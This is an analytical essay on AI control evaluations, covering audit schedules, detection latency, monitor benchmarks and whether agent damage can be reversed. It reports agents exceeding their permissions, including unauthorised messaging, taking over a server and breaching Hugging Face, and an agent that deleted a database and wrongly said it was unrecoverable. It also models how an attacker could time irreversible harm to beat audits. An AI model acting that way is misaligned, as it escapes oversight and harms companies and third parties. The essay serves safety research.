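Audit quality matters most when audits are weekly and least when they are daily, because an attack that one daily audit misses will usually still be reversible at the next two audits. A company that already audits daily would gain more from responding faster, or from preventing the agent from doing anything irreversible, than from better audits.

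Making all three changes at once in the weekly case gives an estimate of 4.0%, which is still well below 10% but almost four times the figure for perfect audits.

### When auditors keep missing the same attack

The 2.6% also assumes that an attack missed by one audit is no harder to find at the next. This would be reasonable if auditors checked a fresh random half of the agent's work each week, but not if they reviewed everything and could recognise only half of the attacks. Every audit would then miss the same attacks, and the estimate with weekly audits would be 5.5%. Switching to daily audits would lower that estimate only to 5.1%, whereas it would lower the 2.6% to 0.5%.

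Most audits probably fall in between. The nuclear industry has a method for such cases, from a 1983 handbook on human error that defines five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level determines how much a failure at one task raises the chance of failing at the next. At low dependence, a first failure moves the chance of a second 5% of the way from its independent value to certainty. The figure is about 14% at moderate dependence and 50% at high dependence.

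Applying these levels to weekly audits that each have a 50% chance of finding an attack for the first time gives the following results:

| Dependence between audits | Chance that an audit misses what the previous one missed | Safety estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.6% |
| Low | 52.5% | 2.7% |
| Moderate | 57% | 2.8% |
| High | 75% | 3.4% |
| Complete | 100% | 5.5% |

The estimate barely changes until the dependence between audits becomes high. An auditor who sometimes repeats a mistake does little damage as long as later audits have a fair chance of correcting it. The serious case is a kind of attack that the auditors cannot recognise at all.

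The levels have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gives no documented basis for its percentages and that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated dependence for eight pairs of actions from records of students starting up a simulated nuclear plant, and the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from only one or two trials in which the student failed at both actions, and the experiment did not involve auditing AI. Still, the range does not support assuming that repeated audits are independent.

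Better evidence would come from showing auditors attacks that their colleagues had missed and counting how many they found. Until a company has done that, a reasonable guide is Whitehead's advice to consider counting two recovery actions if completely separate groups of people attempt them, or if an hour or two separates them. For audits, requiring separate people seems more useful than requiring a delay, because the same reviewer with the same checklist may well miss the same attack a week later.

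### The shape of the delay

The calculations so far use a mean delay of 30 days, but with perfect weekly audits the mean doesn't directly affect the result. The audits catch every attack within seven days, so harm can occur before detection only if the delay is shorter than a week. Extending a delay that is already longer than a week raises the mean but doesn't change the estimate.

Let F(w) be the probability that the delay is at most w days. Redmond shows that, for any distribution of delays, b is the average of F(w) between 0 and τ. So b is at most F(τ), the share of delays no longer than the time between audits. If a company knew only that 5% of successful attacks become final within a week, it could conclude that at most 5% of them would become final despite perfect weekly audits, or 0.5% of all attempts in the example.

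Two companies with the same mean delay can therefore have very different estimates. Suppose the first loses data only by deletion and keeps its backups for exactly 30 days, so the harm always comes 30 days after the attack. Perfect weekly audits with an immediate response would prevent all of it. At the second company, half of the successful attacks have a mean delay of two days and the other half a mean of 58 days, so the overall mean is again 30. If both kinds of delay are exponentially distributed, the same audits come too late for 72% of the fast attacks and 6% of the slow ones. The safety estimate is 3.9%, compared with zero at the first company and 1.1% in the original example.

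The delay and the day of the attack are also random in the model, but an attacker who knew the audit schedule could choose both.

Even without such an attacker, the delays are hard to measure. Wang explains that maintenance engineers can estimate them statistically if they have good enough records of failures and inspections. Without such records, they can ask the technician who repairs a failure how long ago an inspection could have revealed the defect. If an inspection found the defect before it caused a failure, they can ask how much longer it could have gone without repair. Experts have found these questions extremely difficult because nobody normally observes the delay. Until an AI company had good records of its own, its incident investigators would have to answer similar questions about systems that are much newer to them than a pump is to a hospital technician.

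The incidents a company happens to see can also give a misleading picture of the delay. Redmond devotes a chapter to the bias in estimating delays from an incomplete record. In the weekly example, any attack that does lasting harm before the audit must have a delay of less than seven days. The average delay would be about 2.2 days among those attacks and about 33 days among the rescued ones. A company that studied only the attacks that did lasting harm would conclude that it had almost no time to respond. A company that studied only its rescues would slightly overestimate the time. More seriously, its data could include delays under a week only when the audit happened to fall soon after the attack.

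## How long does it take to find out what an agent did?

The audit schedules in these calculations were invented. To replace them with real figures, a company needs to know its detection latency, which is hard to measure for AI agents. Benchmarks can time a detector exactly, because researchers mark the harmful step in advance. Reports of real incidents give calendar dates, but they cover only actions that somebody eventually found.

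### Timing an alert

Tests of monitoring usually record whether a detector caught the misbehaviour, but not when. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that records both. It contains 9,429 *trajectories*, which are step-by-step records of a coding agent's work, averaging about 13 steps each. Every harmful trajectory has a label marking the first harmful step.

The team used synthetic trajectories because companies keep real records private and serious misbehaviour is too rare in them for statistics. It first collected 127 patterns of misbehaviour, some from agents its members had worked with and others from public catalogues of attacks, software flaws and AI failures. It then had GPT-4o and Claude-3 generate pairs of trajectories for the same task. The agent does the task faithfully in one trajectory, while in the other it works plausibly except at a particular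 step, where it does something harmful such as deleting a database or sending out confidential data. A separate language model tried to locate the harmful step, and four annotators with a background in security reviewed every trajectory. Their agreement on the step was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

The main measure is the *Early Intervention Rate* (EIR):

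EIR = harmful runs first flagged 0 to 3 steps after the harm begins / all harmful runs flagged

An alert before the harmful step earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The second measure, the *Intervention Gap*, is the average number of steps from the first harmful step to the first alert. It is negative if, on average, the first alert comes before the first harmful step.

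Suppose four agents each do something harmful at step 6. A detector flags the first agent at step 7, the second at step 2 and the third at step 12, and misses the fourth. Only one of its three alerts was early, so the EIR is one third. The Intervention Gap is the average of 1, −4 and 6, which is 1. A gap of 1 looks excellent even though two of the three alerts came at the wrong time, so the gap is best read alongside the EIR.

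Felicia and colleagues tested four detectors on 216 trajectories, half of them harmful, based on patterns they had not used to develop the detectors.

| Detector | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | EIR | Intervention Gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 kinds of behavioural limit | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Language model judging each step | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
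| Text patterns, with the language model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The detector based on text patterns caught 86% of the harmful runs, but its timing was no better than flagging every run at a random step, which would give an EIR of 0.24. On average, the detector's first alert came five steps before the agent did anything harmful, because ordinary code often matched one of the patterns. Halting the agent at each alert would have prevented a lot of harm but also stopped more than three quarters of the harmless runs.

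The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, flagged about 85% of all harmful runs early (0.954 × 0.89), compared with about 20% for the text patterns. It was weakest when agents gave themselves extra permissions (0.72) or sent data out (0.78), although each category had only about 18 harmful runs.

These figures don't translate directly into a detection latency. The generated trajectories are cleaner than real logs and cover only coding agents. The window is also counted in steps, and three steps might take an agent two seconds or two hours. Three steps are almost a quarter of a 13-step run, but an agent that runs for days may take thousands of steps.

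False alarms also add to the delay. Felicia and colleagues calculate that about 60% of the language model's alerts would be correct in the benchmark's larger test set, where 8.1% of runs are harmful. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct, and staff would have to review about 59 false alarms for each correct alert.

The detectors also saw each step before the agent carried it out. Most of the language model's correct alerts came at exactly the harmful step, early enough to block the action and prevent the harm. The results are therefore better evidence about live checks than about retrospective audits, which have to find the attacks that live checks missed.

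### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give a detailed timeline, including earlier misbehaviour by agents on one of OpenAI's internal servers.

The timing of other cases is less clear. NDTV's *OpenAI Bots Access US Census Data, Company Alerts Dozens Of Organisations* dates a breach of an Australian government website for health statistics to 18 June. It also mentions hacks by models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's incidents went back to April.

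| Incident | Action | Discovery | Containment | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange unauthorised messages on an internal server | From 12 May | Late May, by one team | 5 July, but the agents resumed on 8 July | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents take control of the server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; recognised on 5 July | 5 July | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; by OpenAI, 20 July | 19–29 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July |
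| OpenAI model breaches an Australian government website | 18 June | | | September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | | | 30 July |

The Hugging Face breach had two detection latencies. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within five days of its start and could repair its own systems. But only OpenAI could shut down the agents, and OpenAI took nine days to connect them with the breach, by which time the intrusion had been over for a week.

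OpenAI linked its agents to the breach partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI began its own investigation after an alert about agent activity on its internal systems that had played no part in the breach. While dealing with that activity, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Without the later activity, OpenAI might not have learned of its agents' role until Hugging Face traced that name.

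People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 12 May they began leaving each other messages on the internal server. One team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found the messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, responders took the server offline because they discovered that agents had taken control of it. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again a day later.

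The detection latency for those messages could be two weeks, six and a half weeks or ten weeks, depending on whether they count as detected in late May, on 27 June or on 20 July. Ten weeks seems the fairest figure, because detection includes recognising that an action is harmful, and the responders in June did not treat the messages as a reason to intervene. A company that counted the first alert as detection would report a much shorter latency.

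The response is equally hard to date. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, before it knew about the link to Hugging Face. By 23 July it had shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible, except for one little-used version that staff found and shut down on 29 July. Counted from 20 July, the response took less than a day if stopping the test was enough, and nine days if containment required shutting down every version.

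OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have been faster. It already used *chain-of-thought monitors*, programs that read a model's written reasoning, on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. When it ran its current monitors on records of the incident, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and staff might then have prevented the attack.

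This test may make the deployed monitors look better than they would be on a new incident. OpenAI had used what it learned from the same incident to improve the monitoring for its later reviews, and the deployed monitors may have benefited too. An earlier alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they did not. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, but those rules are too new to have much of a track record.

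### OpenAI's search through its logs

After the breach, OpenAI used its latest monitoring methods to audit the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. The audit showed that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated without permission during one training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. The evidence was therefore in OpenAI's records before the breach, and a regular audit with the same methods might have found it.

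The review later expanded to cover what agents had done on the internet during training and testing. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, about activity that might have affected them. According to NDTV, in some cases agents may have bypassed a website's security controls or made the website harder for others to use. Most of the activity reviewed by then was routine, such as looking up public information to answer a question.

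OpenAI's agents read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the regulator's credentials or changed its data. In the same review, OpenAI found at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere, according to a BBC report summarised in Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI acknowledged that this was not an appropriate use of the data.

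The review was far from complete, so the 53 cases and the dozens of notified organisations are minimum figures. OpenAI expected the review to take months, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not working as fast as it would like. He also said that OpenAI was prioritising by severity. This should reveal the worst cases first, but only if staff can judge a case's severity before examining it closely. Harmful actions that look routine would be among the last to be reviewed.

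Some of the evidence was outside OpenAI's logs. Transluce, an independent research lab, found data on the open web about agents' activities on US government websites. It found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. It also found activity aimed at other government sites, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. OpenAI has also reported incidents in cybersecurity tests that outside organisations ran on its models, and those organisations may hold some of the records that an audit needs.

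The delay-time model assumes regular audits, but OpenAI's review was a single search, prompted by an incident and still unfinished two months later. Nobody had therefore chosen an interval between audits. An unauthorised message sent in mid-May went undetected for at least the two months until the breach was discovered. Any action from May that was still in the queue in late September had been waiting for more than four months.

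### From first action to disclosure

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specialises in AI, compiled the ledger. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.

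A company can't disclose an incident before someone has discovered it, so the median detection latency for these 59 incidents is at most 70 days. It could be much shorter, because some companies may spend weeks investigating, repairing the weakness and warning the people affected before they disclose an incident. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after discovering it. A technology executive told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, but accepted that a company may need time to fix its vulnerabilities before disclosure.

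Confusing disclosure with detection would greatly change a safety estimate. If the delay before harm becomes final is exponential with a mean of 30 days, as in the earlier examples, discovery after 70 days comes too late for about 90% of successful attacks, compared with about 26% for discovery after nine days, as with OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach. A company that used the 70 days as its detection latency might conclude that audits were nearly useless, even though its staff had discovered most attacks within two weeks.

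The 59 incidents may also be unrepresentative, mainly because the ledger can't include harmful actions that nobody has found. If there were 100 incidents in the period and 41 remain undiscovered, the half of the known incidents that became public within 70 days would be only about 30% of the total. The ledger is also missing the slowest disclosures from the last months of the period. For example, an agent's action in August 2026 could appear only if the company disclosed it before Manifold made its count.

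Companies also keep some known incidents to themselves. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee referred to related incidents inside the company. According to Gândul, several of the organisations that OpenAI notified in September asked for confidentiality. The effect on the median is harder to predict. If companies mostly stay silent about minor problems they caught within hours, the typical detection latency could be shorter than the ledger implies.

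eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports OpenAI's view that the industry has no clear standard for disclosing unexpected AI behaviour, particularly when it falls short of a conventional security breach. OpenAI has since introduced its own framework and published six reports of such behaviour. If other companies do the same, the number of known incidents will rise even if agents behave no worse.

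As a security vendor, Manifold also benefits commercially from evidence that companies keep poor track of their agents. Its figures are still worth considering, but the median depends on what Manifold counted as an incident and as the incident's first action. Outsiders will often find those choices hard to check because companies disclose so little. By Manifold's count, only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

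### A target for detection

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies set targets for *mean time to detection*, the average time from the start of an incident to its discovery. Companies should set stricter targets for riskier systems and review them periodically. The paper also recommends automated tools that flag unusual behaviour quickly, and a predefined consequence, such as an external audit, for companies that miss their targets. Sidhu and colleagues accept that harm without a clear beginning will take longer to detect, but they still want companies to detect it as quickly as possible.

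They also drafted an incident report form with separate dates for the start, detection and end, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. With a ledger of these forms, readers could calculate detection latency directly instead of inferring it from the date of disclosure. The form is less useful for measuring response time because it defines the end as the moment when the AI system returns to normal. In the earlier software example, the company's agent could be working properly again while customers were still running the harmful program.

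Legal deadlines for reporting incidents do not limit how long a company takes to detect them. As Sidhu and colleagues describe, the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's law on frontier AI allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These periods start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that takes a year to notice a harmful action can still meet them.

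Automatic monitors can't supply all the data for a detection target either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that calculated its average detection time only from automatic alerts would leave out those incidents, which may well include some of the slowest to be discovered.

The average detection time can also improve when a company misses incidents. In the earlier example, a single discovery after 62 days raised the mean from two days to eight. If reviewers had never found that change, the company would have appeared four times faster at detecting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to reduce the likelihood of undetected incidents, but a company can't count those from its own incident reports. It would need drills in which it plants harmful actions and records how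 many its staff find.

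## How much of the damage can be reversed?

Detecting an agent's attack in time helps only if staff can then undo the damage. The earlier calculation used an invented 90% chance that a repair works after timely detection. Nobody seems to have measured this chance for AI agents, and it depends heavily on the kind of harm.

### Restoring, compensating and neither

If an agent deletes a file and the company has a copy, staff can put everything back as it was. If it orders the wrong goods, the company can return them for a refund, which leaves it about as well off as before, although the purchase still happened. But if it sends patients' medical records to a stranger, neither remedy helps, because the company never lost its own records and no payment can undo the disclosure.

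*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the tools that agents use into five classes based on these differences. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a database |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ordering goods that the shop will take back |
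| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system |
| Irreversible | Nothing would work | Sending confidential data to outsiders |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the person or agent doing the repair already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of everything the agent did could meet the first condition but not the other two. A perfect backup of a leaked file can't undo the leak, because outsiders have already received the file.

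Compensation goes back to a 1987 database design called the Saga pattern. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM has adapted it for AI agents. While planning a job, the system writes a compensating action for each step, and if the job fails, it carries out those actions in reverse order. This works for accidents that stop a job, but a successful attack may look like a job that went well, and then nothing would trigger the compensation.

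A compensating action can also leave something behind. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a table that an agent had added to a database left a second, empty table that the database had created for its own use. That table is harmless, but somebody still has to decide which leftovers are acceptable. The time available to compensate can also run out. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

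Only some of the damage from leaked secrets can be reversed. A company can replace a stolen password so that the stolen copy stops working, as Hugging Face did with some of its credentials in July 2026. But this doesn't undo anything a thief has already done with the password, and a company can't replace a leaked medical history or trade secret.

### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

*POLAR* explains that in classical AI planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions leads back to the state before it. Reversibility therefore depends on which actions are still possible afterwards.

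Suppose a company has one database and one backup. If an agent deletes only one of them, staff can recreate it from the other. An agent that deletes both permanently destroys the data, even though a reviewer who looked at either deletion alone would have called it reversible.

Similarly, an agent can leak a confidential file by reading it and then sending a message to an outside address, even though reading the file changes nothing and sending the message may be routine. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore checks whether the agent has read data earlier in the session. If it has, the software treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the company has approved the destination.

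In records of past tests, this rule would have asked for approval before all 29 successful attacks in which the responsible action could be identified. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have done so for 18. All 11 extra cases come from treating web requests as a way for data to leave, so the result depends on that modelling choice. No attack was interrupted, so the records can't show what the agents would have done after an interruption.

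*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so its later consequences count as part of the damage. If an agent publishes a wrong price on Monday and customers place orders on Tuesday, the company must still honour or cancel those orders after it corrects the price on Wednesday.

The same simple action can be reversible in one setting and permanent in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, while text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. The test methods also differed, so the browsers may not be the only reason for the different results. A safety estimate that always classed closing a tab as reversible, or always as permanent, would be wrong for some of these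 cases.

### Irreversible actions in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the largest count of what agents do in practice. It sampled 998,481 *tool calls*, the individual requests by which an agent runs code, edits a file or sends a message. The calls came from customers who use Claude models through Anthropic's public programming interface. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

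Claude itself made these judgements. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. They also had no reliable way to link separate calls into one agent's session, so they analysed each call in isolation. The two deletions in the database example would probably count as two reversible calls.

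The figure describes one provider between late 2025 and early 2026. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their work. Because the sample consists of calls, an agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts for far more than one that makes a single payment. Some calls may not have had real effects. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its data went through, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were tests.

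Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of jobs can include one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call about 55% of the time. But irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so many jobs would have none and others would have several.

For a control evaluation, the more serious problem is that the 0.8% comes mostly from agents doing what their users wanted. An agent trying to cause harm would choose its actions for the damage they do, and one irreversible action may be enough. The rate among other agents is therefore weak evidence of how often this one would take such actions. Whether it has access to a tool that can do irreversible damage matters more.

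Waghmare and Sufi's list gives a rough idea of what tools are available. It covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They labelled 115 tools irreversible, which is 21.5% of the list and 57% of the 203 tools that can change something. The rest can only read. No single agent would have all of these tools, and the labels are drafts made with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the list. He rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the list did, and six as easier.

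A safety estimate depends heavily on which of these figures we use. The next table uses the earlier example, in which 10% of attacks succeed, the harm becomes irreversible after 30 days on average, and perfect weekly audits lead to an immediate response. Each row assumes a different share of successful attacks whose harm is irreversible from the start.

| Share irreversible from the start | Source of the share | Safety estimate |
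|---|---|---|
| 0% | The original example | 1.1% |
| 0.8% | Tool calls in Anthropic's sample | 1.2% |
| 21.5% | All tools on Waghmare and Sufi's list | 3.0% |
| 57% | Tools on the list that can change something | 6.1% |
| 100% | An attacker who only takes irreversible actions | 10% |

A developer would need the share among successful attacks on its own system, rather than any of these shares. A red team could record it by checking, after each successful attack, whether staff were able to undo the damage. Until then, using 0.8% would mean assuming that attackers choose their actions the way ordinary users do.

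### The limits of rollback

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database without permission. SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin described the incident in public posts. The agent wrote to him that the database could not be restored, but Replit's system had saved checkpoints, and the company was able to reverse the deletion. A Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* said that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim, and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

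Replit's agent told Lemkin that his deleted data could not be restored. If he had believed it and started again from nothing, a recoverable loss would have become permanent. The agent was apparently mistaken, but another agent could make the same false claim deliberately to prevent recovery, so staff should check the backups themselves.

The case was otherwise easy because a missing database is hard to overlook, Replit controlled the system that held the data, and a recent clean copy existed. A hidden change to the data would have been harder to reverse.

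Suppose that on day 0 an agent changes some of the account numbers a company sends payments to. The company copies its records every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. The last copy without the false numbers dates from the night before the attack, and the company deletes it around day 30. If staff discover the change on day 70, all 30 remaining copies contain the false numbers. OpenAI took about 70 days to recognise its agents' unauthorised messages in 2026.

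For harm of this kind, the retention period for backups determines how long the damage stays reversible. Staff who discover the change on day 29 can stop the deletion of old copies that day and finish the repair after day 30. But detection latency has to be shorter than the retention period, and for many attacks it won't be. In the breaches that Farhang and Grossklags examined, victims discovered only about a third within 60 days. A company that kept its backups for 60 days, twice as long as in the example, would have had no clean copy for the other two thirds.

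Keeping one copy from each month for a year would solve the retention problem cheaply. If the attack came just before a monthly copy was made, however, the last clean copy would be almost a month old on day 0 and about 100 days old on day 70. Restoring it would remove the false account numbers, but also about 100 days of real invoices, payments and new customers. The longer an attack goes undetected, the more legitimate work a rollback destroys, and at some point the company may prefer to leave the damage in place.

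Waghmare and Sufi ran a small experiment on three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file after someone had made a later, legitimate edit. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the later edit in all eight tests. A cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it did nothing in all eight tests and left both edits in place. The third method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit. It succeeded in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the four where they were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

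In their test with Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, an agent saved a change and then a colleague saved another. The documented command for undoing the last change removed the colleague's change from the project's history and kept the agent's. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent began, so an automatic check against the original state would have recorded a perfect recovery despite the lost row.

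These tests used small files and databases, and no two edits happened at the same time, so repairs in a busy company are likely to be harder. The tests still show that a drill should check, after a rollback, that the harmful change is gone and that other people's work is still there.

A rollback also covers only changes inside the system. Rubrik, a security company, sells a "rewind" function that uses saved snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Its head of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing every undo by its consequences. For example, cancelling an agent's request doesn't remove data the agent has already copied.

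*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Developers can always roll back the agent's working context by cutting off the most recent part, but they can only partly reverse its effects on the world. The two are harder to separate when an agent keeps a memory for weeks. Deleting a stored fact that turns out to be false is simple, but the agent may have made hundreds of decisions that relied on it. Staff can trace those decisions only if the system recorded, at the time, which facts each decision used. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that most of them cannot identify which decisions to repair.

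A company can learn some of this before an incident by practising a rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollback should be a tested procedure, not just an instruction to go back to the previous version. Restoring service may also require the old settings, the matching versions of every tool and a snapshot of the agent's memory, and a drill can reveal whether any of these is missing.

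### Can agents repair the damage themselves?

Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and counted 452 separate safeguards. Only two (0.4%) covered recovery after an incident, which includes revoking access and notifying the people affected. Another 14 (3.1%) repair what the attack corrupted, for example by cleaning an agent's memory. The count covers literature up to July 2026, not company practice. Most companies presumably have ordinary backups that no paper about agents would mention.

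One of the few studies of recovery is *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, which treats it as a search for the best route from a harmful state to a safe one. A *state* is the condition of the computer at a given moment, including its files, running programs and network connections. Each action by the agent leads to a new state. A complete recovery is a sequence τ (the Greek letter tau) of states and actions that starts in the harmful state and ends in a final state s_T. The function R(τ) scores how well people would judge that recovery. The best policy π*, or way of choosing actions, is then

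π* = arg max E[R(τ)], subject to s_T being a safe state.

The agent should choose the actions with the highest expected score among those that end in a safe state. The score matters because there are usually several ways to reach a safe state. For instance, after installing a malicious update, an agent could disconnect the computer, remove the update, or wipe the disk and start again.

To find out what people value in a recovery plan, the team had language models write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible plans. Twenty people with programming skills first explained their preferences between pairs of plans, and the team used their explanations to choose eight qualities to measure. Another 230 people then rated 1,130 pairs. With the other ratings equal, each extra point for speed or for focus on the main problem raised the odds that people chose a plan by almost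 30%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by about 27%.

That preference is understandable in an emergency, but it could be dangerous after a deliberate attack, because the attacker may have made a second change that a quick, narrow repair would miss. People also often disagreed. For the 130 pairs that received two independent judgements, agreement was only 0.15, where 1 would be perfect.

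The team then built a benchmark of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated Linux desktop, with limits of 15 or 50 steps. The basic agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to repair the harm without further help. In two improved versions, the system drafted ten plans and another model chose one. In the first, GPT-4.1 chose using a written list of the eight qualities, and people preferred the result to the basic agent's about 61% of the time, a gain of 75 points on a scale like that of chess ratings. In the second, a much smaller model trained on the 1,130 judgements chose, and people preferred the result about 67% of the time, a gain of 120 points over the basic agent. The advantage was clearest on tasks with the 15-step limit.

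These percentages measure how often people preferred one repair over another. The preferred repair can still leave most of the damage in place, so using 67% as the probability of restoration in a safety estimate would be a mistake.

The study also assumes that somebody has already identified the harm. In the formal model, an outside classifier correctly labels every state as harmful or safe, and in the benchmark the agent begins with a description of what went wrong. The team made this assumption to study repair separately from detection. In a real incident, staff who have found one harmful change may not know whether there are others, and they would have no reliable label showing when the system is safe again.

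The definition of "safe" allows for lasting damage, because it requires only that the agent has repaired the harm as far as possible. The team acknowledges that some harm is irreversible. In one of the tasks, an agent has posted a link to confidential employee data in a chat channel that the whole company can read. The recovering agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access, and shares the file again in the right channel. It could hardly do more, but anyone who opened the file before the message was deleted has still seen the data.

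## Does the gain survive an attacker who knows about the audits?

In the delay-time calculations, the day of the attack and the delay before its harm becomes final were both random. An AI model trying to cause harm could choose both with the audits in mind.

### The worst attack sets the estimate

A red team usually finds several ways to attack a system, and control evaluations base the safety estimate on the one that does best against the safeguards. Averaging the success rates would make the estimate depend on which attacks the team happened to try. If the team added ten hopeless attacks to one that always works, the average would fall from 100% to 9%, but the system would be no safer. A model that can identify its best attack also gains nothing by picking one at random.

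Rescue can change which attack is most dangerous. Suppose a red team finds a slow attack that succeeds 10% of the time and a fast attack that succeeds only 2% of the time but does irreversible harm immediately. If the weekly audits from the earlier example lead to a rescue in 89% of the slow attack's successes, it succeeds without rescue only 1.1% of the time, so the fast attack is more dangerous.

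| Attack | Succeeds | Rescued after success | Ends in lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 89% | 1.1% |
| Fast | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The slow attack is the attacker's better option under the immediate-loss assumption, and it gives an estimate of 10%. When rescue is counted, the fast attack is better for the attacker, and the estimate is 2%. The audits have therefore reduced the estimate fivefold, rather than ninefold as the 1.1% figure would suggest. Nagaraj and Lee likewise found that detection shifts attackers towards irreversible harm.

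In general, if attack i succeeds with probability s_i and staff then rescue the situation with probability r_i, the estimate is

max over all attacks i of s_i × (1 − r_i).

The company has to apply the rescue rate to each attack before it looks for the worst one. Even perfect audits would leave the estimate in the example at 2%. Halving the fast attack's success rate would lower the estimate to 1.1%, and the slow attack would again be the worst one. If the fast attack succeeded 10% of the time, the audits would not lower the estimate.

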